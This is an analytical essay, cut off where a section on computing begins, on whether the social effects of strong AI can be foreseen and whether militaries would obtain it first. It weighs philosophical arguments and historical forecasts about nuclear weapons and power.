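# Can the effects of strong AI on society be foreseen, and would militaries get it first?

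## What do the two claims say, and what would make each of them true?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, including writing software, planning a military campaign, and running a laboratory's research. Researchers and companies more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

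Two claims about strong AI are often made together. The first is that nobody can foresee its consequences for society. Its best-known proponents are the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The second is that the defence establishments of the major powers would have strong AI first. The investor Peter Thiel, the researcher Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the AI company OpenAI, have made versions of this claim. In these claims, "foreseen" can mean at least five different things and "first" at least three, and a person can be right about some of these while being wrong about the rest.

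### What counts as strong AI

"Strong AI" also has an older meaning that still causes confusion. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the philosophical thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", with understanding and other mental states. To argue against this thesis, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man gets so good at following the rules that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand them.

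Searle grants that the room performs as well as a person does. A machine that performed that well at nearly all cognitive work would be strong AI by the capability definition, whether or not it had a mind. An army that wanted a campaign plan from such a machine, or an employer that wanted to replace its accountants, would have little reason to care whether Searle was right.

Defence writers sometimes switch between the two meanings. *Strong Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Stewart, 2015), written by a State Department official at the US Naval War College, defines strong AI as AI that meets human cognitive capacity, then adds that it might engage in "real thinking". Stewart later argues that a machine needs no emotions or values to give a military an advantage, so only the capability half of the definition matters to the argument.

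A second conflation, of AGI with superintelligence, matters more. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps's university press, treats both as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in every useful domain. Much of the case for unpredictability depends on machines whose reasoning no human can follow. It applies less obviously to a machine that does a staff officer's job about as well as a person does, because societies have some experience of adding competent workers.

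Even the capability definition does not specify which people and tasks set the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general. It also criticizes a definition by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for covering cognitive tasks but not physical ones such as walking.

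These choices change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under one of five families of definition, the one based on task performance, and failed under three others. The result under the fifth, which is based on whether machines replace paid labour, could not be determined without labour data. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but it is hard to dispute that the verdict depends on the definition. The definition also affects who comes first. If a company's model crossed a lenient threshold this year, that company has already won by that standard, even if the race is still open under a stricter one.

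At the start of December 2026, the best systems are somewhere in that gap. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model, Claude. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November and that the proof passed all the main ones, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, has not yet recognised it as solved.

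El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk responded to the news by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His objection matters only if physical tasks count towards superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds that no model can yet build its own successor without human involvement, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), a Hungarian account of recent statements by AI executives.

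Private companies build these systems. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian press, counts 44 major models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026. In September, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both suggested that AGI had arrived with one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. If they are right, a company built AGI first and the claim about militaries is false in its plainest sense, unless some state has an earlier, secret system.

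### Five things one might foresee

A forecaster could try to predict when strong AI will arrive, what kinds of effects it will have, the direction of each effect, its size, or who will gain and who will lose.

The date of strong AI's arrival gets the most attention. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites give a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These descriptions sound nearly alike, but the medians are 69 years apart, so the date seems hard to determine, at least by asking people. We may still be able to forecast other things about strong AI without knowing the date, just as a doctor can say a good deal about what a heart attack would do to a patient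 without knowing when it will happen.

The kinds of effect strong AI would have are easier to name. Stewart's 2015 list has strong AI piloting unmanned aircraft, guarding networks against intrusion, advising commanders, and modelling how other states would respond to sanctions or alliances. Such a list can be correct without showing how much any item will matter.

A forecast can also be correct and still leave open which way an effect will go. Stewart reports two opposite arguments about war, both from the scholar Nayef Al-Rodhan. In one, states that can send machines in place of soldiers go to war more often because fighting no longer kills their own people. In the other, war becomes obsolete because once machines do all the fighting, a battle endangers neither side's people, and winning it no longer forces anyone to give in. Both arguments assume that machines replace soldiers, so someone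 could correctly foresee that change and still not know whether to expect more war or less.

How large the effects will be is also a separate question, as Zweibelson's three categories of opinion show. "Boomers" expect AI to remain a useful tool under human control, "doomers" expect catastrophe, and "groomers" expect something close to paradise if people manage the arrival carefully. Doomers and groomers agree that the effects will be enormous but disagree about whether they will be good or bad, while boomers expect smaller effects than either group does.

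In the scenario that opens Zweibelson's article, countries that seize control of strong AI make about a century of technical progress in several years, while most others benefit indirectly but continue to fall behind. This forecast is about countries' relative positions, so it could be true even if every country ended up richer.

### Hard to foresee, or impossible?

People who say that the effects of strong AI cannot be foreseen may mean that forecasting them is difficult or that it is impossible, and these two readings need very different support.

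Difficulty comes in degrees, and a track record can establish it. If informed people have made many forecasts about comparable technologies and done little better than guessing, that is decent evidence that forecasts about strong AI will also be poor. This claim is compatible with the possibility that better methods or more data could improve forecasts later.

Impossibility means that no method, however good and however well informed, could beat guessing. A poor record cannot establish this, since past forecasters may simply have used poor methods. It takes an argument about why the answer is out of reach in principle. The claim is also more fragile. One method that reliably beats guessing about, say, the direction of effects on wages would refute it for that object. (Reliably matters here: a single lucky hit proves nothing.)

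Stewart writes that it is "impossible at this point to determine exactly" what a commander could do against an enemy armed with strong AI. He then says that the course of AI development so far does make it possible to determine how the commander should approach such an enemy. He advises giving the machine messy problems, such as an insurgency entangled with religion and public opinion, because its thinking will be fast but probably linear. This is quite a specific forecast, but it is consistent with his first statement, which rules out only an exact answer. Even next year's harvest can't be foreseen in every detail. Whether the effects of strong AI can be foreseen is therefore an interesting question only at the level of detail that someone needs in order to act. A finance ministry, for example, needs to know whether wages will fall, but not which firm will cut them first.

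### Three meanings of "first"

A defence establishment consists of a state's armed forces, its defence ministry and the intelligence agencies that belong to that ministry. This is narrower than "government". In the United States it includes the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, but not the Central Intelligence Agency or the Department of Energy, a civilian body that oversees the design of the country's nuclear warheads. It also excludes contractors, even when a ministry pays for everything they make. *narrow ai nanny reaching strategic advantage via narrow ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an intelligence service wins a decisive advantage using narrow AI, meaning AI for limited tasks. In that scenario the armed forces do not come first, and strong AI need not have arrived.

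Getting strong AI "first" could mean being the first to build a working system, the first to have access to it, or the first to control it. Having access means being able to use the system, and controlling it means making at least half of the important decisions about its development and use.

Suppose a company called Halden gets a strong AI working in January. In February it lets an intelligence agency use the system under contract, and everyone else, including the army, has to wait until September. Throughout, Halden decides what to train next, who may have an account and which uses to forbid. Halden is therefore the first to build the system and the first to control it. The agency is the first to have access, not counting Halden's own engineers, who will always have it earlier when a company builds the system. If the agency belongs to the defence ministry, the claim that militaries would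 get strong AI first is true of access but false of building and control. If the agency is civilian, the claim is false in all three senses.

Access without control already exists on a smaller scale, with AI companies deciding which customers may use certain models. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than its ordinary counterpart, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

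A state can also have some power over a developer without putting it under military control. According to Portfolio, Amodei's latest proposals include a public authority that could block the training or release of a model, and independent evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. These civilian inspectors, who would work much as bank supervisors do, might well use the strongest systems before any soldier did. The companies would still make most of the decisions.

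The phrase "defence establishments of the major powers" is also ambiguous. It could mean that at least one major power's military gets strong AI before any civilian organisation in the world other than the developer, or that each major power's military gets it before that country's own civilians. China's armed forces, for example, might get it before Chinese companies but years after an American one. The worldwide reading is the one that matters for the balance of power, and it requires only one defence establishment to get strong AI first.

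### Three routes to being first

A military could invent the system in its own laboratories. The military would then be first in all three senses, unless it gave the results away.

A military could get strong AI first if a company built the system and gave the military access before other customers. In this scenario, as in the Halden case, the military would get only access to the system.

The state could also take over the developer. In Zweibelson's scenario, OpenAI announces strong AI in late 2026, some AI companies sue to prevent a government takeover, the Supreme Court permits seizure, and in 2027 the government invokes emergency powers to take control. A state can also proceed more quietly, using contracts, security requirements and legal threats without changing ownership, which is known as soft nationalisation. A takeover after the system works gives the state control of something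 a company built first, while a takeover a year earlier could make the state the builder as well. In either case, the military comes first only if the defence ministry, rather than a civilian department, ends up making the decisions.

In Zweibelson's account, China gets its system partly by stealing from American companies. Stealing a working system can give a country very early access to it, but doesn't make that country the first to build it.

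### Can both claims be true?

The claim that militaries would have strong AI first is itself a forecast about who will hold the technology when it arrives, and it implies something about who will gain. If nothing about strong AI can be foreseen, then this cannot be foreseen either, so anyone who asserts both claims in their strongest form has no grounds for the second.

The two claims can be partly reconciled by restricting the first to what happens after strong AI arrives. Who builds or seizes the system would then depend on budgets, laws and institutions that people can study now, even if its later effects could not be foreseen. But Zweibelson asks what threat would come from a machine that could produce a million doctoral dissertations in an hour, and answers that it probably depends on which nation or company gets there first. If that is right, we would know something about the effects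 if we knew who would get there first, so the second claim, if anyone could establish it, would count against the first.

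## Is there a proof that the effects cannot be foreseen?

A proof that nobody can foresee the effects of strong AI would have to rule out every method of forecasting them, but people often mean something weaker by "impossible". In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that the word can mean either a mathematical proof from stated axioms or just "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had only used it in the weaker sense. Four well-known arguments might be stronger than that. They concern the growth of knowledge, minds greater than ours, what it takes to predict such a mind, and the way people react to forecasts.

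### Tomorrow's discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to refute historicism, his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell the next stage from them. He summarised his argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
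2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper infers from this that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

Premise 1 is easy to accept. *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected a growing population to run out of food and starve. Malthus relied on the science of his day and couldn't have known what later generations would learn about farming and population control.

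The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Popper's short case for it is that if knowledge grows at all, we will know some things tomorrow that we don't know today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example in *After Virtue* (1981) that he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. By the time the first speaker has explained the rim, the spokes and the hub, he has invented the wheel himself, so he can no longer predict its invention.

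MacIntyre restricts this argument to radically new concepts. A flying machine doesn't count as one, because anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas long before anyone can build one. Strong AI looks more like the flying machine than the wheel, since people were describing it decades ago. But a strong AI might make discoveries that need concepts nobody has yet, and premise 2 does cover those.

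Even then, people can sometimes forecast that a discovery will arrive without knowing what it will contain. For example, mathematicians who don't have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still estimate the odds that someone will find one.

MacIntyre tries to rule out this kind of forecast too, using a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church. Church showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether the statement has a proof. MacIntyre concludes that no program could pick out unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. But Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every statement, and this program would need to pick out only some. If it finds a proof of one statement without announcing it, it can safely predict that one. MacIntyre does not claim to have a strict proof. He says only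 that he cannot make sense of the idea that someone might one day make society fully predictable.

Popper also admitted that his short argument for premise 2 was not a logical proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the 1957 preface, explains that he claimed to have a proof elsewhere. That longer proof, which he published in 1982, is supposed to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If the proof works, we can't solve the problem by asking a strong AI what it will discover, because it couldn't predict that either.

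The premises do not fully support the conclusion, though. Premise 1 is only that knowledge strongly influences history, not that it determines it. Popper saw this and limited his claim to historical developments to the extent that the growth of knowledge can influence them. He explicitly accepted that economists can predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. In McDonough's example, an economist might predict fairly well how a precisely specified tax cut will affect growth over the next twelve months, but not over fifty years.

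So the strength of Popper's argument depends on how much new knowledge comes between the forecast and the effect. Once a machine can do accounts more cheaply than an accountant, an employer needs no further science to replace the accountant, so the argument hardly applies to a forecast of what that employer will do. It applies much more strongly to a forecast for thirty years later, after machines have spent those years doing research. If strong AI speeds up discovery, the argument will also apply strongly to forecasts over shorter periods.

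### An opaque wall

Another argument starts from the kind of mind that will be making the discoveries. The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the first half of it in 1965, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, supplied the rest. Neither man numbered his steps, but together they come to this:

1. People will build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
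2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.
3. The resulting minds would differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of animals.
4. Our models of the future work only in a world that human minds run.
5. Therefore, once these minds exist, we must discard our models, and we cannot know what will follow.

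Premises 1 and 2 are Good's, and they support a claim about speed and power. Whether we could foresee the results depends on premise 4, which Vinge needs but mostly takes for granted. His evidence for it comes from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This is decent evidence that it is hard to write a convincing novel set after the singularity, his term for the arrival of superhuman minds. But a novelist has to imagine daily life in much more detail than a finance ministry needs for its forecasts.

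Vinge also makes forecasts about the period he says we cannot see into. He expects that a world run by superhuman minds would still have plenty of uses for machines of about human ability, as components of larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing. This applies the ordinary economic idea that nobody wastes their best equipment on simple jobs. The forecast may be wrong, but it relies on the sort of model he has just told us to discard.

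The comparison with animals supports premise 4 less than it seems to. A dog that has no idea what its owner does at the office can still learn that she comes home in the evening and that dinner follows.

Premise 3 also has problems. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight, and plainly expects not. Only a better kind of mind would put us in the dog's position, because we could follow a faster mind's reasoning afterwards if we had enough time. Strong AI that only matches people is neither of these, so the argument applies to it only if that AI goes on to design something much better. If superhuman minds never arrive, Vinge expects "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is itself a forecast of the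 effects.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects several replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that if several superintelligences compete, we could predict some of their behaviour from economic rationality. He also suggests that the creators of a superintelligence may be able to influence its values, so we could predict a good deal about the future by asking what the likely creators care about. This second suggestion works only if the creators manage to give the machine the values they intended, which is not guaranteed. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes the safer point that we can at least exclude futures that the laws of physics forbid. He is surely right, but this would hardly help a finance ministry plan.

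Vinge's argument is therefore an impossibility claim in Yudkowsky's weaker sense. Vinge couldn't see a way to forecast past the wall, and his difficulty may have been real, but he gives no reason to think that every less detailed forecast must fail too.

### Must a predictor be as clever as the machine?

Yampolskiy does offer a formal proof. It is a proof by contradiction, meaning that he assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and derives an absurdity from it:

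1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

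The argument depends on steps 2 and 3, and whether they hold depends on how strictly we read "accurately". A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move perfectly when only one is legal, and can often predict obvious moves, such as recapturing a queen, without being able to play like a grandmaster. Step 3 is plausible only if the person must predict every decision correctly, including the hard ones. Yampolskiy words his thesis accordingly, saying it is impossible to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions the system will take, even for someone who knows its final goals.

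Step 3 still has a gap, because a correct prediction need not come from the predictor's own intelligence. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can predict the program's move by setting up the copy in the same way and giving it the same position, without getting any better at chess. One could reply that the copy made the prediction. That is a fair objection if the question is what an unaided person can do, but a society's ability to foresee something should include what it can do with its instruments, as in weather forecasting.

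Yampolskiy also appeals to results from computer science. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram argued that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them.

These results limit general methods and exact predictions, but they leave room for predictions about specific programs and for approximate predictions. Yampolskiy grants in his 2020 paper that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. In his 2019 paper, he cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some automata that are irreducible in Wolfram's sense, Israeli and Goldenfeld built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour while ignoring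 the small-scale details. Their work shows that a system's large-scale pattern can be predictable even when its details are not, including in a system that follows exact rules. It doesn't show that we can forecast the effects of strong AI, because a society is not a cellular automaton.

Yampolskiy himself states the most important limit on the proof. He says that unpredictability in his sense doesn't rule out statistical prediction that is better than random, but it does limit how well such prediction can do, especially when a superintelligence is acting in an unfamiliar domain.

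His narrower claim suits his purpose, which is to find out whether anyone can guarantee that an advanced AI is safe. If a single unforeseen action could be catastrophic, being right 99% of the time isn't enough, and he concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. For a ministry that wants to know whether wages will fall, 99% accuracy would be excellent, and even 70% would probably be useful.

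### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The proof is also about decisions, which are different from their effects. Yudkowsky made this point in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, eleven years before the proof appeared. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to guess either man's next move, or even to tell their levels of skill apart. He still expects the game to end in one of the very many positions in which Kasparov has won, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

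Chess ratings let us put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the gap is 400 points, the exponent is −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect about 91 points, for example from 82 wins and 18 draws. (So 0.91 is not quite the probability of winning a game.) Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99.

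As the gap in ratings widens, a spectator who knows only the ratings therefore becomes more confident of the result, even though the stronger player's moves become harder for them to guess. Yampolskiy accepts this and quotes Yudkowsky on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. He notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would choose but could predict that it would try to win, and it did win.

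This is a good answer to the proof, but it is much less helpful for forecasting what strong AI would do to society, partly because we have no value of *d* to put into the formula. A chess rating summarises a player's past results against other rated players, and strong AI has no such record against governments, markets or armies.

The bigger problem is identifying the goal. In chess, the rules define winning, and both players want to win. Yampolskiy observes that in most real-world cases, people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Even if every strong AI did exactly what its owners wanted, people's goals could differ. A company may want profit and a ministry may want to win a war, while voters want lower taxes and better hospitals. Worley, whose work on AI alignment Yampolskiy quotes in the 2020 paper, points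 out that humanity may not have consistent preferences at all. If so, no outcome would count as society getting what it wants, and we couldn't predict such an outcome the way we can predict that Kasparov will win.

Even if we know a strong AI's goal, we may not be able to forecast the effects we care about. Someone who is sure that Kasparov will win still doesn't know which pieces will be left on the board. If a company tells a strong AI to maximise its profits, we might predict with some confidence that profits will rise, but have no idea what will happen to the staff. The AI may protect or cut their wages depending on which helps profits, roughly as a chess player protects or gives up pawns depending on the position. Most of what people want to know about the effects of strong AI is likewise not determined by its goal alone.

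We can partly defend Yudkowsky's reply by looking at intermediate goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Arbital, an online reference work that Yampolskiy quotes, gives the example of finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Similarly, strong AIs with very different owners would all need energy and computer chips, so we can expect them to increase demand for both, whatever their final goals. However, this reasoning helps us predict the need for power stations more than it helps us predict wages.

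### Forecasts that people read

An astronomer's forecast has no effect on the comet. A forecast about society may change the behaviour that it describes, and the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out the consequences in 1936, in an article on the unanticipated results of deliberate action. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forecast about society assumes that other conditions will stay the same.
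2. Once somebody publishes the forecast, it becomes a new condition, because people take it into account when they act.
3. Therefore, the assumption fails, and the forecast may turn out false because somebody published it.

Marx is the standard example of a self-defeating forecast. McDonough argues that by publishing his account of the flaws in capitalism, Marx showed capitalists how to prevent the revolution he had predicted. In Merton's version, socialist preaching encouraged workers to organise, and their unions then slowed the impoverishment that Marx had expected. Both accounts are plausible, but strikes, elections and better machinery would have changed working conditions even if nobody had read *Capital*, so it's hard to say how much the forecast contributed to its own failure.

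The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which holds only for forecasts that people hear of, believe, and can act on. A defence ministry that forecasts the effects of strong AI and keeps the result secret avoids most of the problem. The conclusion is also only that a published forecast *may* fail. Proving that accurate forecasts are impossible would require a further premise, that forecasters can never allow for their readers' reactions.

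One argument for that addition draws on MacIntyre, who describes how, to predict what you will do, I may have to predict what you will predict that I will do, and so on without end. Each corrected forecast, it seems, would provoke a new reaction, which would then need another correction.

Sometimes the corrections do end. Suppose an institute wants to forecast what percentage of accountants will be out of work in ten years. If it publishes nothing, the figure will be 30%. If it publishes a forecast, each percentage point in the forecast deters enough students from accounting to lower the eventual figure by half a point. A published forecast of *x* therefore produces an outcome of 30 − 0.5*x*. If the institute publishes 30, the outcome is 15 and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 20, the outcome is 20 and the forecast is accurate. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon used a fixed-point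 theorem to show that, for a percentage like this, at least one accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. To find it, the institute would need to know how strongly students react, which is difficult to measure but can be studied.

Predictions can defeat themselves when reactions to them are abrupt. Suppose a new system is dangerous, and the government will ban it if the institute predicts a disaster and allow it if the institute predicts none. If the institute predicts a disaster, the ban prevents it, and if the institute predicts safety, the disaster happens, so either prediction will be wrong. Warnings about AI are often meant to prevent disasters in this way, and a warning that does so has succeeded, even if it later looks like a bad forecast. The institute can still be accurate by saying that there will be a disaster unless the government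 bans the system.

### What is left to forecast

Popper and Yampolskiy are at least right that we can't reliably describe today the radically new concepts that strong AI will introduce, and that we shouldn't expect to predict every move a superintelligence will make. Any detailed history of the decades after strong AI, with its inventions and turning points in order, is therefore guesswork.

But a forecast can also be a range. An economist might say, to use made-up figures, that between 10% and 50% of today's office jobs will disappear within five years of strong AI's arrival. The economist doesn't need to know which discoveries the machines will make to say this. If a forecaster attaches a probability to each of many such ranges, other people can later check whether the outcomes fell inside them about as often as those probabilities implied. Popper's argument is still a reason to widen the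 range for later dates, because more unknown discoveries could affect the outcome by then.

Forecasters can also predict the direction of an effect without predicting its size. If machines come to do a task far more cheaply than people, the price of that task will probably fall. The direction of overall wages is harder to predict, because cheap machines may replace some workers while making others more productive, and the result depends on which effect is larger. We lack evidence about the size of these two effects, but none of the four arguments shows that measuring them is impossible.

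Conditional forecasts are the least vulnerable to the four arguments. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the scholar Peter Turchin, who distinguishes scientific predictions, which test a theory about how societies change, from prophecies, which say unconditionally what will happen. A claim such as "if one company controls the only strong AI, its profits will rise sharply" is not a prophecy, and readers who dislike it can try to prevent the condition without making the claim false. But a conditional forecast doesn't predict whether its condition will hold. That may depend on decisions that officials and executives haven't made yet, and MacIntyre counts such decisions among the lasting sources of unpredictability in human affairs.

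MacIntyre also lists things that make social life predictable, including shared schedules, causal regularities, and statistical patterns that hold even when nobody knows why. Forecasters routinely rely on these. The best argument for Vinge's wall may be that we have observed the social patterns only in societies where people did all the thinking, and some of them could break down when machines do most of it. That would make forecasts worse, perhaps much worse. How much worse is an empirical question, and the record of forecasts about earlier technologies provides some evidence.

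## How well were the effects of earlier technologies foreseen?

A forecast about a new technology can concern the invention, its direct uses, or the effects of those uses on society. Nuclear energy and computer networks are useful test cases for all three, because well-informed people wrote about both early on and we know what happened next. These writers were often right about the inventions and their direct uses but much less reliable about the effects on society, although a few of their social forecasts were excellent.

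### Nuclear energy

The novelist H. G. Wells (1914), in *The World Set Free*, described atomic bombs 31 years before anyone built one. In the novel, a scientist releases atomic energy in 1933, atomic engines enter industry in 1953, and a world war begins in 1956. The physicist Leo Szilard really did think of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but nobody in 1914 could have worked out that date, so Wells was probably just lucky. (Szilard had read the novel a year earlier, and later said that it was how he knew what his idea would mean.)

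Wells also foresaw that aircraft would drop the bombs on cities and that the ground would stay radioactive afterwards. His bombs are otherwise unlike real ones. They burn for weeks or years instead of exploding instantly, and an airman arms each one by biting a stud. Wells also got the order wrong. In the novel, atomic engines come three years before bombs, but in fact the bomb came nine years before any nuclear power station supplied a public grid.

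Wells's social forecasts were less accurate. In his book, cheap atomic energy puts millions of miners and steelworkers out of work, the American suicide rate quadruples, and after the war the world's leaders give up their separate sovereign states. None of this has happened, and the world now burns several times as much coal as it did in 1914. Wells wrote in 1921 that the book's misses "far outnumber the hits", although he stood by its main thesis that science had made sovereign states unworkable.

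By March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had much better evidence. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they told the British government that about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb able to destroy the centre of a big city. They predicted that the wind would carry radioactive material for miles and that no effective shelter would be available on a large scale. They thought the bomb would unavoidably kill so many civilians that Britain might consider it unsuitable for use. But they argued that if Germany had such a bomb, the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start production even if it never meant to attack. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* says this anticipated the Cold War, which seems fair.

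Frisch and Peierls got all this right despite a large error in their physics. According to a note accompanying the 1994 reprint, they misjudged how readily uranium-235 nuclei split, so their estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount that can explode, was about 30 times too small. The plant they sketched would have produced 100 grams a day, enough to reach their estimate of 600 grams in six days, but 30 times as much would have taken six months. They had identified the critical size as their only real uncertainty. The error made the bomb seem easier to make than it was, but it hardly affected their predictions of what the bomb would do to a city.

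Members of the American bomb project made the next forecast five weeks before the first nuclear test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. Franck and his colleagues expected a nuclear arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

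This forecast was impressive because other insiders did much worse. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one within two months. Franck and his colleagues had reasoned that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, because the basic physics was public and Soviet scientists were competent.

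The Franck Report underestimated how quickly atomic weapons would become more powerful. It said a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist "ten years hence", but the first atomic test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. Within nine years the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb roughly 750 times stronger.

Their forecast of how countries would live with the bomb was also wrong. They argued that without international control, the only effective protection would be to scatter America's industry and people so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. Neither international control nor dispersal happened. The two superpowers relied on threats of retaliation, which the Franck group had considered and rejected because they expected a surprise attack to be too tempting. Frisch and Peierls, who said they were not competent to discuss strategy, had forecast this more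 accurately five years before. The Franck group also felt certain that once Americans understood such weapons, they would support every effort to make their use impossible. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% approved of the bombing of Japan.

Later forecasters had more information but were still wrong. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 six states had tested nuclear devices, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, was probably the seventh nuclear power. Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* says this prediction did not come true.

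Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, though, and he qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. Several countries that had explored building a bomb, including Sweden, gave up the idea. Kennedy's warning may have helped to prevent what he feared, or he may have been too pessimistic. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened without the treaties.

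In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His defenders claim that he meant fusion, then a secret research programme, and not the fission that ordinary reactors use. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, disputes this in *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found no sign of fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech. A few days after the speech, when reporters asked Strauss about power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the forecast and said it might soon come true.

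People in the electricity business knew at the time that this was wrong. The president of one utility, Cleveland Electric Illuminating, called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, customers would still have had to pay for power stations and wires. Simple accounting was therefore enough to foresee this social effect in 1954, but the head of the responsible agency got it wrong.

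### Computing and networks

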